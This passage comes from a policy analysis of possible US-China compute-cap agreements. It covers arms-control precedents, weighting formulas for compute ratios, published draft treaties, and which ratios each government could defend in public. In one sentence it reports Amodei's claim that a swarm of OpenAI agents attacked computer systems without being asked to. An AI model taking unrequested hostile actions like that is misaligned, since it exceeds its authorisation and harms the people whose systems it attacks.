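Kissinger's office expected critics to say that the agreement ratified Soviet superiority. It answered that launchers were the wrong measure. The United States led in warheads, and the agreement allowed it to continue fitting its missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target, which would roughly double the number on its main land-based missile force. It also had better submarines and more bombers. In its notes, the office advised comparing the agreement with what would happen without one, since the Soviet Union was building launchers quickly and the United States had no plans to build more on land. The office added that new American weapons would be ready about when the agreement ended, which is the "future success" argument that later worked on Chinese respondents.

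Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat, attacked the idea that advantages in things the agreement did not count would last. According to a State Department summary, he said Soviet missiles could carry four times the total payload of American ones, and the Soviet Union was free to put more warheads on them. He argued that America's lead in warheads was therefore temporary, while its disadvantage in launchers was written into the agreement.

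In September the Senate voted 56 to 35 for Jackson's amendment, which asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold American intercontinental forces to lower levels than the Soviet Union's. Nixon's White House supported the amendment, and it became law on 30 September as part of the *Congressional Joint Resolution on the Interim Agreement* (1973). Congress still approved the unequal freeze, so it accepted the administration's defence for a temporary agreement, but within four months it had rejected that defence as a standard for the next one. Congress was presumably more willing to approve the freeze because officials presented it as "essentially a holding action", in the words of a history reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation (2021).

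In July 1974, American negotiators were still seeking more missiles with multiple warheads to make up for having fewer launchers. According to a briefing from that November in the Ford Library, such advantages were very difficult to weigh against each other, especially because both countries were about to deploy new weapons. That month, President Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed in Vladivostok on equal ceilings instead. Each country could have 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, of which 1,320 could carry multiple warheads.

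A compute agreement would raise the same problem. Washington could argue that a low chip ceiling would matter less to China because it has more electricity or more factories that could use AI, but the two sides would have no agreed way to convert those advantages into chips. An agreement that counted only TPP would also leave out software and memory, both of which can change while the treaty is in force.

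Neither case shows whether a government could defend today's stock ratio of about 7:1. The gaps in 1922 and 1972 were less than 2:1. Warships and missile launchers also had no commercial use, whereas a cap on AI chips would restrict ordinary businesses. An American president could easily meet Jackson's standard, because any compute ratio of 1:1 or higher keeps the United States from being inferior. Chinese negotiators could still quote it to ask why China should accept a lower ceiling than its rival when the US Congress refused to.

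## What could equality or dominance mean as a ratio?

"Equal" and "dominant" turn into a ratio only after negotiators choose something to count. Neither government has made that choice in public, so any number attached to these words is an inference. Most ways of dividing a total use the same formula. Each country has a weight, *w*, and its share is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights:

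share of country *i* = *w*ᵢ ÷ (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)

The naval treaty of 1922 is a simple example. France and Italy also signed it, as a US Navy history notes, and the five countries' tonnages, in thousands, were 525, 525, 315, 175 and 175. The total was 1,715, so the United States had 525 ÷ 1,715, or 31%, and Japan had 18%. The ratio between two countries is one weight divided by the other, so the US-to-Japan ratio would have been 1.7:1 even without France and Italy.

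### Five weights

| Weight | United States | China | US-to-China ratio | Shares of world total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per country | 1 | 1 | 1:1 | 0.5% and 0.5% |
| Population | 340 million | 1,400 million | 1:4.1 | 4% and 17% |
| Economic output, market prices | $31.8 trillion | $20.7 trillion | 1.5:1 | 25% and 16% |
| Economic output, purchasing power | $31.8 trillion | $43.5 trillion | 1:1.4 | 14% and 20% |
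| Present stock of compute | 72% | 10% | 7:1 | 72% and 10% |

The population figures are rounded, and the output figures are International Monetary Fund (IMF) projections for 2026. Bursa's *The world's largest economies in 2026* gives both countries' output at market prices. Purchasing power figures value goods and services in every country at US prices, so the US figure stays at $31.8 trillion. StatisticsTimes' *Projected World GDP Ranking* (2026) puts China $11.7 trillion ahead on this measure, which makes its figure 31.8 + 11.7 = $43.5 trillion. The world shares use totals from the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) of $126 trillion at market prices and $223 trillion at purchasing power. The shares are approximate because these totals come from a later edition than the country figures.

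China's Global AI Governance Initiative claims equal rights for countries regardless of size or strength. The most literal reading is that every country gets the same amount of compute. Allocating compute by population would make a country's share depend on its size, and allocating it by economic output would make the share depend on economic strength, so neither fits the Initiative's wording well.

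Population weighting gives each person, rather than each state, equal weight. China has long compared greenhouse gas emissions per person in climate talks, but its main AI texts don't do the same for compute. If the United States now has 14 million H100-equivalents and China has 2 million, the ratio of the totals is 7:1. There are about 41 for every thousand Americans and 1.4 for every thousand Chinese, so the ratio per person is 29:1. Relative to economic output at market prices, the ratio is 4.6:1.

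Which country should have more compute depends on whether output is measured at market prices or at purchasing power parity. Market prices are probably the better basis, because computing equipment costs about the same everywhere and accounts for most of the cost of building a data centre (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Cheap Chinese labour and land therefore don't make a data centre much cheaper, and purchasing power figures exaggerate how many chips China can afford.

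Negotiators could also combine population and economic output. If population counted for 40% and output at market prices for 60%, the US share would be 0.4 × 4% + 0.6 × 25% = 16.6%, almost equal to China's at 0.4 × 17% + 0.6 × 16% = 16.4%. Negotiators could choose the weights to get the ratio they want, even if the formula looks principled. The IMF's formula for members' quotas is also a weighted blend, although governments have not fully applied it. The actual quotas, which largely determine votes, are about 17.4% for the United States and 6.4% for China, a ratio of 2.7:1.

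The last row of the table is a freeze, which uses each country's present holdings as its weight. The two governments would have to agree on a count. Epoch AI's shares give 7:1, while AI Frontiers puts the current ratio between 9:1 and 12:1. They would also have to decide whether to freeze amounts or shares. If the total grew by half and the shares stayed fixed, the American stock would rise from 14 million to 21 million and China's from 2 million to 3 million. The ratio would still be 7:1, but the gap would grow from 12 million to 18 million.

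Whether a freeze would help or hurt China depends on what would happen without one. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China will have 15% of the world's compute by 2031, Europe 5% and other countries 11%. That leaves 69% for the United States, a US-to-China ratio of 4.6:1, so a freeze at 7:1 would hold China back. Epoch expects Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia, in which case the same freeze would probably protect China.

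### How large a lead is dominance?

Dominance implies a minimum ratio of US to Chinese compute rather than a particular share. If it means having more compute than any other country, any ratio above 1:1 is enough. If it means having more than half the world's compute, the ratio would have to be above about 1.6:1. This assumes that other countries keep their share of about 18%, which would leave China with 32% if the United States had 50%. Trump's 2025 order calls for the United States to "sustain and enhance" its dominance. Sustaining it would require a ratio of about 7:1, and enhancing it would require a higher one.

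American officials and senators often measure the lead in months, which can be converted into a ratio with two assumptions. The first is that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model of given ability to a third each year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, cites this as a historical trend. The second is that each country's training compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI finds the computing power of AI chips sold has been doing.

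Together these multiply a country's effective training compute by 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 each year. A country that is *m* months behind has 1 ÷ 7.5^(*m*/12) of the leader's effective compute.

| Lead | Ratio if compute keeps growing | Ratio if a cap stops growth |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.7:1 | 1.7:1 |
| 9 months | 4.5:1 | 2.3:1 |
| 12 months | 7.5:1 | 3:1 |

The senators who wrote to the Commerce Department in November put China six to nine months behind, which corresponds to a ratio of 2.7:1 to 4.5:1. Parrack's estimate of 3.5:1 between leading labs falls inside that range. The match may be partly luck, because the calculation ignores differences in talent and data, and assumes that neither side copies the other's models.

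The last column assumes that under a cap compute stops growing but algorithms keep improving, so the follower's effective compute grows only threefold a year. A ratio of 3.5:1 would then amount to a lead of nearly 14 months instead of about seven. On these assumptions, Washington could keep its present lead in months with a lower ratio under a cap than without one.

### Counting US allies

The White House put allies on the American side in its AI Action Plan but didn't list them. The Group of Seven (G7) is a convenient example. Its other members are Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada, which together have roughly 445 million people and economic output of $23 trillion at market prices, or $29 trillion at purchasing power parity. The second column of ratios adds these figures to the American weights and leaves China's unchanged.

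| Weight | United States to China | G7 to China |
|---|---|---|
| One per country | 1:1 | 7:1 |
| Population | 1:4.1 | 1:1.8 |
| Economic output, market prices | 1.5:1 | 2.6:1 |
| Economic output, purchasing power | 1:1.4 | 1.4:1 |
| Present stock of compute | 7:1 | between 7:1 and 9:1 |

Including allies changes the first four rows much more than the last because allies have many people and large economies but few AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*, Germany, Japan and France had marginal shares of the world's AI clusters in May 2025.

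Equal national quotas, the most literal form of equality, would give the G7 seven times as much compute as China, about the same as the present US lead over China. The US and its 18 close allies in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would together have 19 times as much. China could respond by counting the at least 37 countries that signed the WAICO agreement, though joining an AI organisation does not make a country an ally.

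The case for counting allies together is partly practical. The Carnegie Endowment argues that no democracy, including the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and that democracies should pool their land, electricity, capital and supply chains. If they did, many American-owned chips might sit in allied countries. Those chips would count toward the host country's quota if national quotas were based on location, but toward the US quota if they were based on ownership.

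### A ceiling, a minimum and a path to parity

A uniform ceiling limits the size of each training run but not a country's total compute. Similarly, the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited each American or Soviet underground nuclear weapon test to 150 kilotons but did not limit the number of warheads.

A ceiling's effect on the largest run depends on how high the ceiling is. Suppose an American lab could do a run of 7 units and a Chinese lab one of 2 units, a ratio of 3.5:1. A ceiling of 10 leaves that ratio unchanged. A ceiling of 4 limits the American lab to 4, so the ratio falls to 2:1. Any ceiling of 2 or less makes it 1:1.

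A country with more chips can still do more runs. An H100 working at half its peak speed on 8-bit numbers performs about 3 × 10²² operations a year, so a run of 10²⁴ operations takes roughly 32 chips running for a year. With 14 million H100-equivalents, the United States could in principle complete about 440,000 such runs a year, while China, with 2 million, could complete about 63,000. The ratio of total compute stays at 7:1, as does the ratio of copies of existing models that the two countries can run.

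A guaranteed minimum addresses a different problem, faced by states that lack the compute to train frontier models. According to *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development*, a 2025 paper from Oxford, these states can rely on American or Chinese systems and risk "dependency", or use less AI and accept "weakness".

Suppose a treaty guaranteed each of the UN's 193 members 0.1% of the world's compute, or about 20,000 H100-equivalents based on the world total at the end of 2025. The guarantees would take up 19.3% of that total, and the treaty could divide the other 80.7% in proportion to present holdings. The US share would be 0.1% + 0.807 × 72% = 58.2%, and China's would be 0.1% + 0.807 × 10% = 8.2%. The ratio would still be about 7:1, because both countries would contribute in proportion to what they have. If the United States alone supplied the minimum for the 191 other countries, its share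 would fall to about 53% and the ratio to 5.3:1.

Gradual convergence starts from present holdings and moves towards equality by an agreed date. The idea comes from climate policy. In the 1990s Aubrey Meyer and the Global Commons Institute proposed "contraction and convergence", in which the world's total emissions would shrink while each country's allowance moved towards the same amount per person. Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution backed the idea in 2000, but governments never wrote it into a climate treaty.

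The formula for a country's share after *t* years of a transition lasting *T* years is:

share = (1 − *t*/*T*) × starting share + (*t*/*T*) × final share

The path below applies Meyer's plan to the United States and China alone and ends at equal total compute after five years. A strict copy of the plan would end at equal compute per person, a US-to-China ratio of 1:4.1. Stocks are in millions of H100-equivalents and are calculated assuming the treaty lets the combined total grow by 15% a year.

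| Year | US share | Chinese share | Ratio | US stock | Chinese stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 7:1 | 14.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 4:1 | 14.7 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 72.5% | 27.5% | 2.6:1 | 15.3 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 1.9:1 | 15.8 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 57.5% | 42.5% | 1.4:1 | 16.1 | 11.9 |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 1:1 | 16.1 | 16.1 |

The United States never has to reduce its stock on this path, and 15% is the lowest steady growth rate that allows this. If the total stayed at 16 million, the United States would have to give up 1.2 million H100-equivalents a year. Half the fall in the ratio comes in the first year, because China starts with so little that a modest addition lowers the ratio sharply.

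China would still have to obtain the chips this path allows it to own. It would need to add 1.7 million H100-equivalents in the first year and 4.2 million in the fifth, compared with Huawei's 2026 output of 880,000. The path is also very restrictive by current standards, because the two countries together could add only 2.4 million in the first year, about a tenth of what Epoch expects Nvidia alone to produce in 2026.

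If both countries added the same amount of compute each year, they would reach parity without a schedule of shares. AI chips typically last only a few years, so once both countries had retired the chips they started with, they would own only what they had added since, in equal amounts.

### What published proposals would give each side

MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, is the most detailed of the published treaty proposals. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations everywhere, as well as further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³. The main limit is about a third of the 3 × 10²⁴ operations DeepSeek used to train V3 in 2024. Any run above 10²² would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities, where inspectors could check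 how the chips were being used.

The draft would therefore set the same limit on the largest legal training run for the United States and China, a ratio of 1:1. It would also give them equal authority, since both would be initial members of an executive council that acts only by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of the council's technical staff. The articles on training and chips set no national quotas, so the ratio of the two countries' total compute would start at its current level.

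That ratio could then fall, because Scher and colleagues would presume approval for chip sales between members, while current US rules presume denial for the most advanced chips going to China. Sales of chipmaking machines would still need the council's consensus, so Washington could keep blocking them. The council could also limit the world's yearly chip production to replacements and modest growth. The draft doesn't divide that limit between countries, and doing so would require the same choice of weights.

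Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead". This seems to apply more to future models than to present ones. American companies could keep running the best models they already had, on about seven times as much compute, but could train better ones only at a scale that China could match.

Other proposals also rely on a common ceiling. The main provision of *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap*, drafted by Akash Wasil and Andrea Miotti, would ban developing AI systems above a set amount of compute. According to a comment on *International Treaty for Global Compute Caps*, a related policy paper suggested exempting a multinational consortium. The commenter thought this was a very bad idea, arguing that nobody knows how to build such systems safely, whoever is in charge. An exemption would also require the United States and China to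 agree on what share of the consortium each controlled.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" to prevent training runs above a critical threshold. Governments could enforce the threshold through controls built into chips or through supply chains, licences and export controls. The threshold would be the same for everyone, but enforcing it through export controls would give more power to the United States and its allies, which dominate the supply of advanced chips.

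The AI Futures Project offers *AI 2040*, a scenario built around a US-China deal, as a recommendation and not a prediction. According to *A Short Summary of AI 2040*, both countries would declare their compute and pause new training, then resume it with their research open to each other. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, so that each could threaten the other's compute if the deal collapsed. The summary does not mention what share of compute each country would have.

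*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, describes worldwide caps of 100,000 to 100 billion H100-equivalents, depending on how much privacy users have. It also objects that the plan leaves disputes over dangerous training methods to a majority of nations "weighted by bargaining clout". This applies the share formula to votes instead of chips, but with an undefined weight. If clout were measured by compute, the United States would have seven votes for each Chinese vote. China would have more votes than the United States if the measure were electricity or industrial robots, where China leads according to the critique.

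*US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* calls on Trump and Xi to ban unsafe AI, but a ban defined by safety does not set a compute ratio.

The clearest published US-China compute ratio is still the 8:1 or 9:1 that AI Frontiers recommends for export policy. AI Frontiers warns that the current rules could allow as many as 2 million H200 sales to China. If China had 2 million H100-equivalents and the United States had 14 million, sales on that scale would cut the ratio from 7:1 to 3.5:1. Washington would pursue the recommended ratio through its own decisions on chip sales, without asking China to agree to it.

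## Which ratios could each government defend in public?

An American president who wanted a compute cap, at any ratio, would first have to explain why the United States had changed its position on limits on AI. Officials have rejected global governance of AI, but not every kind of agreement. In 2025 the United States told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that it would engage with other countries while resisting "unnecessary restrictions", which leaves room for a restriction that Washington considers necessary and negotiates itself. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, also left room for agreement in June 2026, when he said that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but open to closer collaboration on some technology and cyber issues, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world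 harms’* (2026).

A treaty with China alone would avoid the objection to supranational bodies, but not another objection in the AI Action Plan. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* recounts that the White House complained in the plan about the Chinese Communist Party's growing influence over international efforts to govern AI. China has one of 193 votes in the General Assembly but would have half the say in a two-country treaty.

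The most obvious new argument is that AI has become more dangerous. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, made it in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He called on developers to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. He wanted companies in democracies to agree on limits and their governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He also argued that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI".

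Republican leaders were not persuaded. According to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States couldn't have a moratorium without losing its edge over China. Chinese experts in the report thought both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. Amodei's promise to protect the lead might therefore make a slowdown easier to sell in Washington but harder to sell in Beijing.

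RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century* (2025) suggests a narrower argument. It uses a distinction between two AI races that Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, drew in testimony to Congress. On this view, the United States should compete hard in ordinary applications such as drug discovery and drones, but make sure that nobody builds superintelligence. A president could then say that a cap affected only the race to superintelligence. Trump has made that argument awkward by calling all of AI "super intelligence".

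Trump might find it easier to present a cap as a peace agreement. Tsinghua CISS thinks his wish to be seen as a peace president leaves room to extend the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, though it advises against rushing into military talks. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, warned before the September talks that key groups might not take slowing AI seriously until one of the two governments called it a priority, or at least a possibility. Neither government appears to have done so in public.

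### Official sentences for and against each option

The tables below match six options to official positions that a supporter or opponent could cite. None of the speakers was discussing a compute cap, so every match is an inference.

| Option | For use in Washington | Against it in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen stocks, about 7:1 | Executive Order 14179: "sustain" AI dominance | The same order: "enhance" it |
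| Fixed US lead, 2:1 | BIS, January 2026: Chinese capabilities that "do not exceed" America's | AI Action Plan: "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance |
| Parity, 1:1 | White House, May 2026: "fairness and reciprocity" | AI Action Plan: "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance |
| Shares by population, about 1:4 | None | Kratsios: equity as an excuse for centralisation |
| Convergence on 1:1 | Bessent, November 2026: "balance and reciprocity" | AI Action Plan: "achieve and maintain" dominance |
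| Uniform ceiling | AI Action Plan: "the largest AI ecosystem" sets the standards | Vance, February 2025: the most powerful systems will be American-built |

| Option | For use in Beijing | Against it in Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen stocks, about 7:1 | Xi, September 2026: "competition within measure" | Global AI Governance Initiative: "equal rules for all countries" |
| Fixed US lead, 2:1 | Position paper, December 2021: no absolute military advantage | Initiative: "equal rules for all countries" |
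| Parity, 1:1 | Initiative: "equal rights to develop and use AI" | Five-Year Plan: seize the high ground in AI applications |
| Shares by population, about 1:4 | Xi, July 2026: prevent "new historical injustice in AI" | Initiative: equal rights regardless of "size" |
| Convergence on 1:1 | Initiative: narrow the gap in AI | Xi to the Politburo, April 2025: self-reliance |
| Uniform ceiling | Initiative: "equal rules for all countries" | Wang, September 2024: no "seeking unfair advantages" |

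### How large a lead would Washington have to keep?

A freeze at about 7:1 would preserve the present lead, and a president could reasonably call that sustaining dominance. People who want the lead to grow would oppose it. In a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), its chairman, John Moolenaar, asked the Commerce Department to hold China's total compute to 10% of America's, counting both the chips China makes and the chips it buys. He meant that 10:1 ratio as a minimum, because he also asked for an "overwhelming and ever-widening gap". If the United States has 14 million H100-equivalents and China has 2 million, China is already at 14%, so a freeze would lock in a ratio lower than the one Moolenaar requested. He has since dropped the 10% limit from his bill, the SCALE Act, which would instead allow exports of chips up to 110% as powerful as the best that China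 makes in quantity.

The best American argument for 2:1 comes from the same letter, in which Moolenaar agreed with Lutnick's goal of keeping more than 50% of the world's AI compute in the United States. This may be the closest any senior American official has come to naming a share, although the goal was about the world total, not the lead over China. If other countries kept their present 18%, a 2:1 split of the rest would meet the goal, giving the United States 55% and China 27%.

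Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Noah Tan, whose article for AI Frontiers recommended 8:1 or 9:1, think 2:1 is probably too generous even as a limit on sales of particular chips. China would also need years to reach it. If the American stock stayed at 14 million H100-equivalents, China would need another 5 million, nearly six years of Huawei's current output. American opponents would certainly point out that, until then, a treaty with limits of 14 million and 7 million would stop only the United States from adding to its stock.

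Washington could shorten the wait by selling China chips. But Rubio said in May that it would be "dumb" to sell America's cutting-edge technology to a country that could copy it and "leapfrog" the United States, according to Fudan CGAIG's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes an American choice between making deals with China and strictly enforcing limits on compute, with a middle path more likely than either. A 2:1 cap would require a clear decision to make deals.

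### Would any unequal quota be acceptable in Beijing?

A published quota that put China below the United States would conflict with "equal rules" at any ratio, even 1.1:1. If this inference is right, an American offer to move from 7:1 to 2:1 would give China much more compute without giving Chinese officials a much better public argument. The size of the ratio matters more for China's position on military AI, because there China objects only to an absolute advantage.

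In the 19th century, foreign powers forced China to sign what Chinese people call the "unequal treaties". Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in *MAD problem*, says that this experience has made officials wary of agreements that might slow China's development or lock it into second-tier status. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not agree to slow AI down if the deal puts it "permanently in second place". Salib and Goldstein want Washington to use the threat of throttling trade to obtain a mutual deal instead.

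China accepts unequal rules in other areas. In 1992 it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries, including China, keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. A critic could fairly say that Beijing objects to unequal rules mainly when they give China less. But China has accepted a much smaller quota than America's at the IMF, where the same formula applies to every member and China can ask for more as its economy grows.

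A compute treaty could likewise set the same rule for both countries and still produce an unequal result. If it limited each country's compute growth to 10% a year, the United States could add 1.4 million H100-equivalents in the first year and China 200,000. The ratio would stay at 7:1 for as long as both built the maximum allowed. Beijing might be able to defend that for a few years, but defending it indefinitely would be much harder, since any Chinese critic could calculate that the ratio would not change.

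American analysts disagree about whether China wants limits on AI. NIPP (2026), a nuclear strategy think tank, believes China strongly prefers AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat while American law makes American companies comply. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire believes that Beijing would treat limits on its AI as arms control, which Chinese military strategists have described as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages. Beall recounts hearing a similar view in Beijing in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. When he mentioned how the United States and the Soviet Union had built up nuclear coordination, his counterpart replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

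These views conflict less once we specify the type of limit. A country that is behind has good reason to want limits that slow the leader and to refuse limits that preserve the gap. By this reasoning, China would resist a 7:1 quota but might welcome a ceiling that American labs reached first. This is consistent with China's refusal to negotiate over nuclear warheads while the United States has far more of them.

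McGuire thinks Washington should widen the gap before it negotiates. He puts China eight months behind and thinks much stricter export controls could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. China would then probably see even modest limits on American AI as in its interest. Under the assumptions used earlier to convert months into ratios, a lead of that length would mean the United States had 21 to 56 times as much effective training compute as China. A gap that large could make Beijing keen to slow the United States down, but Zhao says Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior counterpart, and a larger gap would make a freeze look even more like an unequal treaty. McGuire's strategy would work better for a uniform ceiling than for a quota, because a ceiling would mainly restrain the leader. But a president might struggle to explain why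 the United States should accept a ceiling just after pulling so far ahead.

Analysts in China have written more about who sets the terms than about ratios. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted by the newsletter AI Safety in China, wants cooperation to be reciprocal and says China would not accept review or compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". Researchers at CGAIG, Fudan's AI governance centre, expect China to reject "conditional approval" of chip purchases as a substitute for fair market access. They argue that accepting American testing and revenue-sharing could amount to recognising Washington's authority over supply chains. By the same reasoning, Beijing would have trouble defending even a generous quota if China could fill it only with chips that needed an American licence.

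That objection probably matters more to some Chinese officials than to others. Lizzi Lee, writing for DigiChina, distinguishes "security hawks", who will accept American chips only as a short-term measure while China builds its own industry, from "development boosters", who want to relieve the shortage of compute. The boosters might support an unequal ratio that came with a reliable supply of chips, while the hawks would probably prefer a worse ratio that China could reach by itself.

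### Could Washington defend parity?

Nobody could plausibly call American dominance "unquestioned and unchallenged" if China had as much compute. A spokesperson could still try to defend parity by quoting Kratsios's promise that America would win "on the merits" and arguing that, with equal compute, Americans would win because their companies were better. But Kratsios also cited superior American chips as evidence of the country's lead, and a comparison based on merit would normally include chips.

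Bessent has made parity harder for the US government to defend. Fudan CGAIG reports that in May he said the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that he called keeping that lead "of utmost importance". A treaty that ended the US lead in compute would weaken his stated reason for holding talks.

Parity would also have few supporters outside the government. Even Anthropic, whose chief executive wants to slow AI down, argues that democracies must lead in AI and calls compute the most important ingredient in developing the best models. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, told the House committee on competition with China that he expects AI systems to start meaningfully accelerating their own improvement, and that the first country to reach that point will gain an advantage that "may never be closed". If he is right, even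 a few years of parity at the wrong time could permanently end the United States' lead. This is a prediction, though, and Chinese labs have so far followed American advances within months.

Parity would cause China a different problem, because the Initiative claims equal rights for every country, and Brazil and India could ask for the same amount. A treaty that allowed the United States and China 8 million H100-equivalents each and every other country fewer would resemble the "exclusive groups" that China condemns. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* called it naive to assume that countries in the middle tier of Biden's chip quotas would meekly accept "permanent subordination". Kratsios complained that the same quotas had put India in "a supposed second tier". Opponents abroad could therefore quote either government against a treaty that ranked countries.

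Dividing compute by population would give China about four times as much as the United States. It would also give India slightly more than China, which Chinese officials would not want to explain at home. Probably no American administration would defend this option.

Convergence offers China an answer to the fear of permanent second place, because the treaty would set a year for the inequality to end. An American president would have to defend that date as the end of the US lead, which is at least as hard as defending parity today. A slower start might make this easier. If the ratio fell in equal steps over five years, it would be 5.8:1 after one year and still 2.2:1 after four. If each country's share changed in equal steps instead, the ratio would already be 4:1 after one year.

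On the slower path, each government would be betting on whether an early lead lasts. If Alperovitch is right, the country that leads in the next few years may keep its advantage whatever happens later. China would then gain little from parity in year five, and a Chinese critic could call the promise worthless. If he is wrong, China would gain a great deal, and an American critic would have the stronger complaint.

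### Would a uniform ceiling protect the American lead?

A uniform ceiling on training runs best fits "equal rules", since the same limit would apply to the United States, China and Laos. It would also leave the United States with about seven times as much compute as China. A president could say that America still had the largest AI ecosystem, was still competing in every ordinary use of AI, and had agreed only to stop the most dangerous training runs. This argument follows Beall's distinction between two races and is probably the most promising public case for any cap.

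Washington would lose its ability to train larger models than China can. How soon would depend on the height of the ceiling. Suppose the ceiling equals the largest American run today, the largest Chinese run is 3.5 times smaller, and Chinese training compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. China would reach the ceiling in about 16 months. A ceiling low enough for China to reach today, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, would remove the American advantage in size immediately.

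If the size of the largest run matters most, the United States would give up the most valuable part of its lead under a uniform ceiling and keep the rest. But a larger stock of compute also allows more experiments, which improve the algorithms that every run uses, and more copies of existing models, which can increasingly do AI research. If such research becomes the main source of progress, the United States would keep much of its lead under the ceiling, and Beijing would have more reason to object than Washington. Scher and colleagues would restrict dangerous AI research as well as training, which would reduce this advantage.

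A Chinese opponent could also object that American companies would keep any models they had already trained above the ceiling, while Chinese companies could never legally train their own. The same rule would apply to both countries, but they would start from unequal positions, which fits Wang's phrase about "unfair advantages". The treaty could require companies to lock those models away, but American companies would fight hard against losing their best products.

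Some analysts doubt that either government wants a limit of this kind. Fudan CGAIG's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) cites a Brookings analysis suggesting that the two countries need ways to report incidents and communicate in a crisis even if they reject hard limits on AI capabilities. A commentary in China-US Focus argues that neither country is content to preserve the status quo in military AI, so each new deployment pushes the other to catch up. It would therefore be hard to persuade either military to accept a cap that froze the present balance, whether it limited stocks or training runs.

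American critics would object that the ceiling would hold back US companies and that nobody could verify compliance. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* warns that if the United States limits its own companies, other countries can use the time to catch up with or overtake it. The same article argues that nobody could tell a lab that obeyed a treaty from one that broke it, because AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage". This second objection is stronger against a ceiling on training runs than against a limit on chip stocks. Inspectors can count chips and use TPP as a rough equivalent of tonnage, but to measure a training run they would have to know what thousands of chips had been doing for months.

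### Could counting rules let both governments claim success?

In September 2026 the two governments published different lists of what they had agreed. They could presumably also announce different ratios for the same chips. In a hypothetical case, the United States has 14 million H100-equivalents and uses 10 million of them only to run finished models. China has 2 million, including 500,000 it made itself, and uses 1 million of the 2 million only to run finished models. It rents another 1 million abroad and uses them all for training.

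| What the treaty counts | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips in each country | 14 million | 2 million | 7:1 |
| All except Chinese-made chips | 14 million | 1.5 million | 9:1 |
| All chips, plus those China rents | 14 million | 3 million | nearly 5:1 |
| Only chips used for training | 4 million | 1 million | 4:1 |
| Only chips used for training, plus those China rents | 4 million | 2 million | 2:1 |

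An American official could tell Congress that the United States had kept a 9:1 lead, while a Chinese official, describing the same hardware, told reporters that the gap had narrowed to 2:1. Each official would need the public at home to pay little attention to the other's announcement.

**Allied compute.** A treaty could count only the chips inside the US and China. If American companies then put another 4 million H100-equivalents in allied countries, Beijing could announce that the ratio was still 7:1, while Washington could say that its side had 9:1. But China would probably count those chips as American. Analysts at Fudan CGAIG already describe the US export programme as an attempt to secure worldwide adoption of American AI hardware. If the treaty instead limited what allies could host, they would have to agree to limits they had not negotiated.

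Smuggled chips raise the opposite problem, because China would have to declare them for the count to be accurate, and Washington would have to accept them as part of China's quota. This would be a bad time to propose such an amnesty. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) says that $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips are in Chinese hands, and Nvidia's chief executive had to tell Congress in December that his company had broken no trade laws.

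A treaty that exempted chips used for inference, which means running a finished model rather than training one, could limit the most worrying work while letting both economies keep using AI. Washington has excluded weaker chips from a count before. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) reports that Biden's diffusion rule did not count the H20, which Nvidia sold mainly for inference, towards national quotas. But many chips can do both jobs, so an exempt data centre could start training a model without changing its hardware. The exemption would also cover chips running AI systems that do research, which may soon matter as much as chips used for training.

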